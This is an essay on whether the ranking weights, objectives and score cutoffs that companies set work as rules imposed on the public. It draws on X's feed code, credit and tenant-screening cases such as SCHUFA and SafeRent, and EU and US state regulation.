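# When Company Ranking and Scoring Systems Make Rules for the Public Without Its Consent

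## What companies decide when they build a recommender or a score

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, products or search results each person sees. A scoring system gives a person or business a number or grade that others act on, as a bank does with a credit score. Private companies build and run most of the systems of both kinds that people encounter in daily life. Their staff decide what each system is meant to achieve, how much each piece of evidence counts and where the cutoffs fall. Those decisions can determine which posts reach an audience, who gets a loan or a flat, and which drivers keep working.

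Some people see these decisions as ordinary product design, a matter for the company and its customers. Others see them as closer to legislation, since they set rules for large numbers of people who never chose the company to make them. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the systems work, because the choices are made at particular points in the system and some of them look like technical facts.

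### How a recommender orders a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, which makes the feed unusually well documented. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version of that code fills the default "For You" page in four stages. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and accounts the user does not. A model predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on, and the system combines those predictions into one score per post. Filters, some before scoring and some after, remove posts that fail an eligibility rule. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

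Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's recommender handles a reply from someone who pays for a blue checkmark when the viewer does not follow that person. About 35 sources supply posts from strangers, and X's settings determine which sources run and how many posts each contributes. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. A model then predicts 15 reactions, using the author's checkmark as one of its inputs. The system turns the predictions into a score, multiplies it by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and multiplies it by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these default settings, the reply keeps 0.5625 of its original score. If X has switched them on, four more filters drop posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. People at X chose the sources, the 48-hour limit,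 the list of reactions, the two discounts and whether Grok's labels can remove a post.

Meta's systems follow a similar sequence. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the software collects posts from a user's friends, Pages and groups, leaves out those flagged for violating the company's Community Standards, and orders the rest by their predicted value to the user. For the video tab, Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 1,000 videos for more careful scoring, after which the system orders the top 200 by score.

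All these settings serve an objective, the measurable quantity that a company builds the system to raise or lower. The company has to choose one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that banning bad results is not enough, since a rule against promoting false stories does not settle which true ones a news app should put first. Objectives also differ with the business. An online shop can aim fairly directly at profit, while a subscription service needs people to stay for months, which current designs handle poorly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, social media companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those measure the attention they sell to advertisers. That account is probably too simple. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical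 paper on feeds and authenticity, repeats earlier researchers' observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and X's filters support this.

A company has to put posts in some order, and showing the newest first is also a ranking. It uses recency as its only signal and favours people who post often. Withrow and Weissmann (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, report that many early platforms showed the newest posts first, but few now rely on that order alone. Withrow and Weissmann, who oppose most regulation of feeds, also point out that tailoring is useful, because without it a music service could not suggest an unfamiliar artist and a hiking app could not suggest a nearby trail.

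### What the weights do

A weight is the number that sets how much one signal counts in a ranking or score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the weight from the prediction it multiplies. Estimating whether a user will reply is "a forecasting task", so X can check the estimate against what the user does next. The user's behavior cannot show that X chose the correct weight for a reply, which is "a judgment made by the platform".

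In an invented example, a system has to choose which of two posts to put at the top of a person's feed. A model predicts the chances that the person will like, comment on and share each post. For each post, the system multiplies each chance by its weight and adds up the results.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
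| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

A ranks first with equal weights, but B ranks first if comments and shares count five times as much as likes. The predictions are the same in both columns and may be perfectly accurate. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, so multiplying all three by ten would not change it. B moves ahead once a comment and a share each count for more than 1.5 likes. A company will set the ratio above 1.5 if it wants conversation and below 1.5 if it wants easy approval. Better data about this user cannot determine which goal the company should choose.

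Real weights cover a much wider range. In 2023, Twitter's formula weighted a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1 and a reply at 13.5. Li and Gao note that X had cut the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider analysis, lists other weights from the same release: 20 for copying a post's link, 4 for following someone, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

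The weights in such a list multiply the predicted chances of actions, not counts of past actions, so one report does not simply cancel 468 likes. A 1-in-10,000 chance that this viewer will report a post takes about 0.023 off its score, roughly what a 5 percent chance of a like adds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, also points out that some weights are large to make up for the rarity of the action. A weight therefore mixes a technical correction with the company's judgment of the action's worth, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

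Outsiders often cannot see the weights a company uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 code, all with a default of zero, because X set the working values elsewhere. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that Twitter stored its formula apart from the code because it needed to adjust the formula frequently. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which an X user named Mick interprets the successive public releases, reports that X has continued to make adjustments, changing the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps.

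Changing a recommender's weights can leave the order of posts almost unchanged. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 system, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, and then substituted X's 2026 weights. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. Li and Gao argue that the decision to add the predictions matters more than the particular weights, because addition lets a post with many predicted likes make up for a lack of predicted replies. A company could instead hold a post's score down until its predicted replies and quotes pass some minimum, so the structure of the formula is also a choice. Researchers have studied by experiment the separate question of whether a different order changes what people believe or do.

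### How a score becomes a decision

The developer of a score first chooses what to predict. For a credit score, that is usually some form of default, which the developer has to define, for instance as a payment 90 days late within two years of borrowing. The developer also picks the records to learn from, fits a model to past borrowers and converts the predicted risk into a number, commonly on a scale where higher means safer.

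Up to this point the score is a forecast. It affects applicants only when a lender sets a threshold, the cutoff at which they are treated differently, and decides what that treatment will be. The lender might refuse the loan, charge a higher interest rate, require a guarantor or have a loan officer take a second look. Often one company computes the score and another sets the threshold, so an applicant who wants to complain may not know which of them made the harmful decision.

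Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and is deciding between a cutoff of 620 and a cutoff of 600. These figures are invented.

| | Cutoff 620 | Cutoff 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 300 | 220 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused, and would have repaid | 240 | 170 |

Lowering the cutoff from 620 to 600 lets in 80 more people, of whom 70 repay and 10 default. If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, the extra loans bring in $35,000 and cost $30,000, so the lender makes $5,000 more with the lower cutoff. If each default costs $4,000, the lender makes $5,000 less. The two cutoffs are equally profitable when a default loses seven times what a repaid loan earns. This calculation includes only the lender's money. It leaves out the 70 people who would repay but are denied a loan under the higher cutoff, and the 10 who take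 on a debt they cannot pay under the lower one. The lender decides how much weight, if any, to give each group.

It might seem that the lender should simply take the more accurate option. The cutoff of 600 does produce fewer mistakes, since it corrects 70 wrongful refusals at the price of 10 bad loans. But a plain count of mistakes treats refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one as equally serious, and that is a judgment about costs, which the accuracy figures do not contain. Few lenders would accept where it leads. Of the 220 people still below the line at 600, 170 would repay, so approving every one of them would cut the number of mistakes by another 120. No fact about accuracy alone says which cutoff is right. (A real lender is also worse off than this one: it never learns what the people it refused would have done, so it has to estimate the bottom two rows of the table.)

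### Five cases, and the people in them

It would be easy to build a theory about corporate rulemaking from one alarming example. Five cases that differ in size, in stakes and in how easily a person can walk away make a better test:

- A very large social feed and its weights. Meta personalises Facebook's feed for more than 2 billion users, so a change to one number can alter what a sizeable part of humanity sees.
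- A lender's credit-score cutoff. The lender refuses every applicant below a certain number, as in the example above.
- A tenant-screening score. A screening company turns an applicant's credit, eviction or criminal records into a number or a recommendation and sells it to the landlord, who may turn the applicant away because of it.
- The rating below which a ride-hailing company removes a driver. Passengers give stars, but the company chooses how to average them and what average is too low.
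- A small bookshop's recommender. The shop's website suggests further titles to someone who has just bought a novel, and the customer can ignore them or buy from another shop.

The bookshop example tests whether the argument is too broad. A bookshop owner also chooses an objective and some weights, and an argument that condemned the owner for imposing rules on the public would probably be too broad.

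These systems affect people who have different relationships with the company. Stray and colleagues, who survey ways to involve affected people in recommender design, list users, content producers, platforms and non-users. Because this section also covers scores, it distinguishes four groups outside the company. Users are the people who use the service, such as the reader of a feed, a bookshop's customer or a landlord who buys a screening report. Suppliers provide what the system orders or matches, and include people who write posts, publishers whose books the shop sells, and drivers. People scored are those the system gives a number or grade. Bystanders don't deal with the system but are affected by its results, like a voter who has never opened Facebook but whose neighbours get their news there.

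One person can belong to several groups. A driver is both a supplier and a person being scored, and anyone who posts on a feed is both a supplier and a user. The groups also differ in what they have agreed to. A Facebook user has at least clicked to accept a set of terms, but a rental applicant may never have heard of the screening company, whose customer is the landlord.

### The argument

The argument below is for treating some, but not all, of these choices as a public matter. Some of its steps may hold for the driver's rating but not for the feed or the bookshop.

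1. Some of the choices that companies make about objectives, weights and thresholds are rules: general prescriptions, with future effect, for a class of people or cases.
2. Some of these rules bind. They settle outcomes that the people concerned cannot practically avoid.
3. The people whom these rules bind have not consented to them.
4. Power to bind people without their consent needs legitimacy, meaning a moral right to exercise it.
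5. A company does not get that right from owning the system, from its customers' freedom to go elsewhere, or from the state's having handed it the task.
6. Therefore the company owes the people it binds some public procedure. It might publish a proposed change and answer objections before the change takes effect, or let affected people help choose the objective, the weights or the threshold.

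## When a design choice is a rule

American courts have argued for eighty years over what counts as a rule, because a federal agency generally has to consult the public before it makes one. They start from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2010) describes a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes "law or policy". An order is an agency's final decision on a matter other than making a rule, such as a licence application.

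The Act covers only federal agencies, so it places no duty on X or a bank. Its definition of a rule is also too broad to adopt unchanged. Tomlinson (1976) noted in *Publication in the Federal Register of Interpretations of General Applicability* that, read literally, it covers any statement an agency makes on law or policy. The words "or particular" also extend it to measures aimed at a single firm, such as the approval of its future prices, which most people would call a decision. Under a narrower definition that suits companies better, a rule is a general prescription with future effect that someone applies to a class of people or cases.

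A bank makes a decision when it turns down one applicant, Ms Ortiz. It makes a rule when it tells its staff to turn down everyone who scores below 620, and staff apply that rule when they turn down Ms Ortiz. It issues guidance when it tells staff that applicants who score below 620 often have trouble repaying but lets them decide. A nudge steers people towards one option but leaves the others available and easy to choose, as when the bank's website lists its own insurance first. A physical barrier, such as a speed bump, differs from a rule, such as a speed limit, because it works without anyone applying it. The bump slows every vehicle, including ambulances.

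A ranking formula can be a nudge to one person and a rule for another. A reader can ignore a feed's ranking by scrolling past the top post, but the author of the post in ninetieth place cannot, because the formula determines where the post appears.

### Code as law

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, made the best-known case for treating software as a kind of law in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that people's behavior is constrained by law, social norms, market prices and architecture (the built environment). Software constrains people in the same way as architecture. For example, a website that demands a password keeps intruders out rather than punishing them afterwards. Lessig summed up this argument as "code is law" and concluded that decisions about the design of the internet are decisions about social policy.

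Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepts that code regulates but denies that it is just another kind of architecture. Like a wall, software is automated (it runs without further human judgment) and immediate (it prevents conduct instead of punishing it). Unlike a wall, it is also plastic, because a programmer can make it draw any distinction she can state precisely. A speed bump slows ambulances along with other vehicles, whereas X's code can discount a reply for viewers who do not follow its author without discounting it for those who do.

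Grimmelmann argues that software therefore applies rules and never standards. A standard such as "drive with reasonable care" leaves someone to weigh the circumstances, whereas a programmer decides how software will respond to every possible input before any case arises. In his words, "The algorithm is the rule." People can often ignore a legal rule that nobody chooses to invoke, but they cannot ignore a software rule. Software can also apply rules that the people subject to them cannot see, and it can fail suddenly and badly.

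Some readers found the idea empty. *Regulation by Software*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, records the complaint of Dan Simon and others that if every designed object regulates, then toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes do too. Plasticity is a partial answer, since a toothpick does not sort people into classes and treat them differently. But a pocket calculator also runs an algorithm, and it doesn't govern anyone. The claim that "the algorithm is the rule" therefore needs a way to pick out the programs that settle how one party will treat another, and judges have had to find one.

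### Three systems that went to court

The furnaces at McLouth Steel's plant in Trenton, Michigan, produced a type of sludge that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed as hazardous. In 1981 the company asked the agency to exempt its sludge. The EPA used a mathematical model to decide. Staff entered the amount of waste and the concentration of toxic substances leaching from it, and the model predicted how much of those substances would reach a well, using worst-case assumptions instead of actual site conditions. The predicted levels of lead and cadmium were too high for an exemption, and the EPA refused the request in 1986. McLouth sued, arguing that the model was a rule and that the agency had never properly opened it to public comment. The EPA replied that the model was a non-binding policy, "one of many tools".

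The EPA lost in *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether the model had a present binding effect, which depended on whether it constrained the agency's discretion. The judges gave more weight to what the EPA had done than to how its lawyers described the model. The EPA had told another steelmaker, LTV, that it would not consider criticisms of the model. Out of about 100 decisions, the agency could point to four in which it had rejected the model's predictions. Three of those involved faulty input data, and in the fourth the exemption depended on the applicant's testing every batch of waste under the model. None of the four showed that the EPA was willing to question the model itself. The court sent the case back and let the EPA choose between adopting the model as a rule, with proper public comment, and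 keeping it as a policy while hearing every challenge to it with an open mind.

The model in *McLouth* only predicted contamination, and separate health standards set how much lead was acceptable. The model still became a rule because officials would not hear arguments against it. A model that predicts default can become a rule in the same way.

The same court considered airport body scanners in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), or *EPIC v. DHS*. In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested the scanners, which produce a crude image of the unclothed body, as the main form of screening at a limited number of airports. Early in 2010 it decided to use them everywhere, and by the end of the year it had 486 of them at 78 airports. More than 30 organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had asked for a public rulemaking. The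 TSA answered their other concerns but ignored that request.

In court the TSA argued, among other things, that it had only stated a policy and could stop using the scanners at any time. The court rejected this argument. An agency's pronouncement is binding "as a practical matter" if it appears binding or if the agency applies it that way, and passengers have to go through whatever screening the airport is using that day. Passengers could choose a pat-down, but the TSA had not argued that this made the procedure non-binding, so the court did not consider the point. The court also found that the scanners intruded on privacy in a way that metal detectors did not, and that this intrusion was serious enough to require public comment. It told the agency to act promptly but let it keep using the scanners, because stopping them would have disrupted security.

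The TSA proposed a rule in March 2013 but had still not issued a final one more than two years later, according to a court petition published by the Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group. A court upheld the final rule in 2017 in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

For about seventeen years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided how many hours of home care each disabled Medicaid recipient needed. In 2016 the department gave the task to an algorithm, which used the answers to 286 questions to put each person in one of 23 tiers. The tiers ranged from 6 to 81 hours of care a week, and a nurse could not move anyone to a different tier. Seven recipients sued. One of them, Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, had her care cut from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she went without food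 because she could not prepare her own meals.

The department's published notice about its new care programme did not mention the algorithm, and a letter to recipients promised "the same services" under a new name. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court decided only that the seven plaintiffs would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and it upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018, the trial court barred the algorithm across the state until the department properly adopted it as a rule, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

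*Ledgerwood* is weaker authority than the two federal cases on what a rule is, because the department had itself adopted the new method as part of a rule and the dispute was over whether the notice told the public enough. Winning was also of limited benefit to the recipients. The department brought the algorithm back by emergency rule, which the state's high court accepted 5-2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that a legislative subcommittee then cleared the properly noticed version, though one of its chairmen told disabled witnesses that the algorithm was "not the system we want".

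### A test for a company

The cases suggest that a design choice is a rule if the company has decided in advance how it will treat a class of cases, and if nobody who can change the answer in a particular case will hear an argument against the formula.

An outsider could check this by asking how often staff override the system, and why. If a complaints desk removes someone else's debt from an applicant's file, it corrects the input without changing the formula. The EPA did the same in three of its four exceptions.

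A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 620 has made a rule, unless its officers regularly approve people below 620 because they think the score is wrong about them. A tenant-screening score is advice to a landlord who weighs it against references, but it becomes the landlord's rule if the landlord always follows it. A ride-hailing company's rating cutoff is a rule unless a reviewer can keep a driver on by deciding that average stars are a bad measure of that driver. Facebook's weights are a rule about where posts go, since no staff could hear arguments over each placement. The bookshop's weights are also a rule, which is an awkward result.

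The bookshop's appearance on this list is less alarming than it looks, because "binding" has two meanings in these cases. In *McLouth*, the model bound the agency's own officials. In *EPIC*, the court asked whether the passenger had to comply with whatever screening was in use. A formula is a rule if it binds the people or machines that apply it, however much or little it binds the people it is applied to. The bookshop's formula is a rule because it completely binds the shop's software, but it doesn't bind customers at all and can be as harmless as a chess club's rules.

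Agencies have to consult the public because Congress made that a condition of their power. A company's weights might pass the courts' test without the company having the same duty. Still, lawyers have used the language of rulemaking for private bodies before. Snyder's *Private Lawmaking* (2003) applied it to stock exchanges and credit-card associations, where "one private group makes rules that govern much larger groups". Snyder kept the word "law" for rules that predict what a court will do. A ranking formula can be a rule without being law in that sense.

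### Bugs, experiments, learned weights and personal feeds

Fixing a bug does not seem to create a rule. If X means to multiply strangers' replies by 0.75 and a typing error makes it 0.075, correcting the error restores the old rule. The bug itself, however, may amount to a new rule. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) recount that Colorado's benefits system made decisions with more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. The system ended breast-cancer patients' Medicaid coverage based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Programmers usually introduce such errors by accident, but Calo and Citron still regard them as an unauthorised assumption of rulemaking power.

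A bug in a company's ranking or scoring system also works as a rule while it runs, and it fully becomes one when the company learns of it and leaves it in place. The company can call any change a fix unless it has recorded the weight it meant to give each factor.

A two-week experiment on one percent of Facebook's users fixes in advance how the system will treat a class of more than 20 million people, so it is a rule, though a short-lived one. The company is running the experiment to find out whether the change works, so it is open to the results, but it is not open to anyone's objections during those two weeks. The case law does not settle whether such an experiment counts as a rule, because the *EPIC* judges ruled on the decision to use the scanners everywhere, not on the earlier field test. An experiment's brevity seems a good reason to ask less of the company if the effects are also brief,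 as when a post ranks lower for two weeks and loses some readers. That reason does not apply when the company removes a driver under an experimental cutoff, because the driver is still out of work after the experiment ends.

Nobody writes down the weights inside a machine-learning model. A training procedure adjusts them, often by the million, until the model predicts well. Grimmelmann met a similar difficulty in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. Its program determined its reply to any position, yet nobody, its programmers included, could apply its rule except by simulating millions of steps. He concluded that a rule need not be something anyone can put into words. (His claim that a program can take account only of facts its programmer thought relevant has aged less well, since training can pick up patterns that no programmer had in mind.)

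People at the company chose the model's objective and training records, and they gave the instruction to act on its output. A bank manager who writes "Refuse anyone to whom the model gives more than a 10 percent chance of default" adopts all of the model's weights, which nobody wrote, much as a legislature can adopt a technical standard that few of its members have read.

A rule can be general even if its results differ from person to person. A tax schedule is general, though people on different incomes owe different amounts. A personalised feed may never show two people the same thing, but X's 0.75 discount applies to every stranger's reply, whoever is looking. The Arkansas algorithm also assessed each recipient individually under a general rule. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), observed that automated systems combine rulings on individuals with rulemaking, which had separate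 procedures in administrative law. An engineer who buries one named account by hand, however, is making a decision rather than a rule, and that may be worse than making a bad rule.

### Rules that change by version

Some rules change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) credits Calo and Citron with a worry about "rulemaking by model iteration rather than public comment". An agency repeatedly replaces a model with a slightly different version. Each change looks like maintenance, and nobody announces a new policy, but together the changes produce one.

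A lender could retrain its model every month and keep its cutoff at 620. If each new version refused 5 more applicants in every 1,000 than the last, the lender would refuse 60 more in every 1,000 after a year, yet it could truthfully tell anyone who asked that its cutoff had not changed. X's feed is a real example on a smaller scale. Between August and December 2026, the weight on "not interested" became about 29 percent heavier in four steps, an average of less than 7 percent a step.

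A reviewer who compares each version with the last one will miss this kind of change. The reviewer would do better to compare it with the last version the company explained to the people affected, and to compare outcomes as well as settings. In Li and Gao's reconstruction of X's feed, very different weights produced almost the same order of posts, so large changes in settings can have little effect. In the lender's case, the rule changes even though the number stays the same.

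The worry applies less directly to companies than to agencies. An agency must follow set procedures to make rules, and it violates those procedures if it makes rules by updating software. A company isn't bound by such procedures, but the people affected are in the same position, since they may have learned to live with one version and now be subject to another.

### Can a secret formula be a rule?

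Two leading twentieth-century legal philosophers would say that all this uses the word "rule" too loosely. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a social rule exists only where people treat it as a standard, guiding their own conduct by it and criticising those who break it. Otherwise there is only a regularity in behaviour. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), described law as an effort to govern human conduct by rules and listed eight ways a ruler can fail at it, such as keeping the rules secret, making them unintelligible, or changing them so often that nobody can keep up. In Fuller's view, a ruler who fails completely in any of the eight ways has not made law.

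A secret ranking formula does badly by these standards. Nobody can consult it, and nobody accuses a poster of violating the weight it gives to replies. Boing Boing's blog post *Is software better law than law?* (2004) reports how Grimmelmann scored software on Fuller's list. Software beats law on three counts, including consistency, but loses on publicity and comprehensibility. Those two matter most to a person trying to follow a rule. A company publishes its content policy so that people can obey it, but it does not set its ranking weights for that purpose. Abiri passes over this difference and calls both "content policies and ranking frameworks" rule systems.

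One reply, which is partly right, is that suppliers do try to follow the formula by guessing what it rewards and changing what they make. Some X users go through each release of the company's code and publish the weights for others to act on. Where the guesses are roughly right and the formula stays the same for a while, it guides conduct. But people also adapt to the weather, and a farmer who plants early because of rain is not obeying a rule. A poster who acts on a false rumour about the formula is guided by the rumour, not the formula. The reply fails altogether for a rental applicant who has never heard of the screening company, because she cannot adapt to a score that she doesn't know exists.

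Asking who is supposed to follow the rule is more promising. Hart himself allowed for rules that direct officials rather than the public. The Arkansas tiers directed nurses, not patients, and a lender's cutoff directs a loan officer or a piece of software. The people who apply such a rule can know it well even if the public doesn't.

American law also treats an unpublished rule as a rule. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that fails to publish a rule it should have published may not use it against anyone who did not actually know its terms. That provision would be pointless if unpublished rules did not count as rules. The TSA kept its detailed screening procedures from the public, and the court still found that it had made a rule.

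Hart and Fuller are still right that a secret formula gives nobody a reason to obey it. A poster who games it does nothing wrong merely by doing so, and the company cannot claim for it the respect that people owe to a good law. But secrecy only makes the formula a defective rule. If secrecy stopped it from being a rule at all, a company could escape every duty that comes with making rules by keeping them secret.

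## When a score binds the person scored

A bank's cutoff of 620 binds the loan officer who has to apply it. How tightly it binds Ms Ortiz, who scored 610, depends on her other options. If another lender will assess her finances for itself, the refusal only loses her an afternoon. If every lender buys the same score and uses the same cutoff, she cannot borrow.

A score's binding force is the degree to which it decides an outcome that the person scored cannot practically avoid. It depends on how closely the lender, landlord or employer follows the score, and on whether the applicant can get the same thing from someone who doesn't follow it.

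Comparing applicants just below the cutoff with those just above it is a good way to measure a lender's reliance on a score, because the two groups are alike in almost everything else. It is better than counting how often the lender's decisions agree with the score, which would exaggerate that reliance, since an officer who never saw the score would also turn down most people with three recent defaults. Suppose the cutoff is 620, and a lender refuses 90% of applicants who score 619 and 10% of those who score 620. The score then determines the outcome for about 80% of applicants near the cutoff. If the lender refused 45% and 40% instead, the score would determine the outcome for about 5% of them, and it would be fair to call the score advice.

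### The agency that only sends information

Scoring companies usually say that they advise their customers, who make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

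The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself such a decision.

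The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score itself counts as a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not owe OQ an explanation. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

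The ruling has large consequences for an agency because Article 22 prohibits such a score unless the person explicitly consents, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's statute on scoring qualified as such a law, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score can therefore count as a decision at a bank that follows it but only as advice at one that doesn't. That is the right result if the test is whether the score is binding in practice. But it makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how other companies use its scores, and it gives those companies a reason to say they consider other factors too. Comparing outcomes for applicants on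 either side of the cutoff would be a way to check whether they do.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered what an agency must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court weighs the secret against her rights. Sending her a formula would not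 be enough, but the judges suggested that the company might tell her how different data about her would have changed the result.

An explanation like that is more useful to someone whose record contains a mistake than to someone who objects to how the formula weights a correct record. The second person has a right to contest the decision, but a reviewer who runs the same formula on the same data will get the same score.

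SCHUFA has since developed a new score with 12 criteria, whose points people can add up themselves. This removes much of the secrecy, but nobody outside the company has a say in how many points each criterion is worth. In 2024 the German government proposed a new statutory provision on scoring, but the bill lapsed with the early election of February 2025.

### How much reliance is enough?

Legislators elsewhere have tried to define how much a person must rely on a score before the law treats it as more than advice. Their wording matters most in cases like that of a loan officer who reads every file and can overrule the score, but follows it 98 times in 100.

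| Test | What triggers it | Does it cover this officer's decisions? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | The lender "draws strongly" on the score | Probably | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 act | The score is a "substantial factor" | Yes | Replaced by the 2026 act |
| Colorado, 2026 act | The score "materially influences" the decision | Yes, if it affects the outcome | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
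| California, 2024 draft | The score is "a key factor" in a human's decision | Yes | Dropped |
| California, final rules | The software "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making | No, if she really analyses the file | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "substantial factor" as an AI output that assisted in a decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, considers this a harder standard to meet. The state's attorney general can define this standard further, and took comments on draft rules until 26 October 2026 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). In May, the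 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act.

California moved further in the companies' favour. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) first proposed to cover software whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. The version it approved in July 2025 covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* explains that "substantially replace" means using the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

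The CJEU's test depends on results and California's depends on procedure, so they can produce different answers for the same office. A California lender could escape the rules by having a trained reviewer with real authority review every file, even if its refusals did not change. Some reviewers would use their judgment and agree with a good score. Others would accept the score because they were tired or worried about having to justify an exception. The rules cannot easily separate the two, because both follow the same steps and sign the same form. Colorado's act comes closer to addressing this problem by defining meaningful human review as review by someone who, among other things, "does not default to the system output", but the attorney general will still need evidence of how often reviewers depart from that output.

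The Colorado act covers only some of the five cases. It includes loans and home rentals but leaves out search, content moderation and product recommendations, and therefore the social feed and the bookshop. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an "employer-employee relationship", which probably excludes a ride-hailing driver who works as an independent contractor. That omission is hard to justify by how strongly the score binds the driver, because a driver whose rating falls below the cutoff loses work just as a dismissed employee does.

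Colorado's act will let residents who lose a loan or a flat because of a score have wrong data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. But it does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". Like the EU's right to an explanation, the act mainly helps people dispute the facts that go into the formula.

Some European rules apply no matter how heavily a lender relies on a score. The EU's consumer credit directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles a borrower to human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer took part. The EU's AI Act will add duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, including credit scoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December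 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### SafeRent and Workday

American applicants have mostly had to rely on discrimination law. The same question arises there, because scoring companies reply that they did not make the decision.

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score that was too low for approval. She sent the building's managers evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years, and they replied that they "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". By the previous section's test, the score had become the landlord's rule, because the managers would not consider an argument against it.

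In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the plaintiffs alleged that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers, partly because it counted old debts but not the voucher, which would pay much of the rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let the main housing discrimination claims proceed. The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million. For five years, it must also leave its score off reports on applicants with vouchers and have a third party validate any new score it develops for them. Because the case settled before trial, no court decided whether the score was unlawful.

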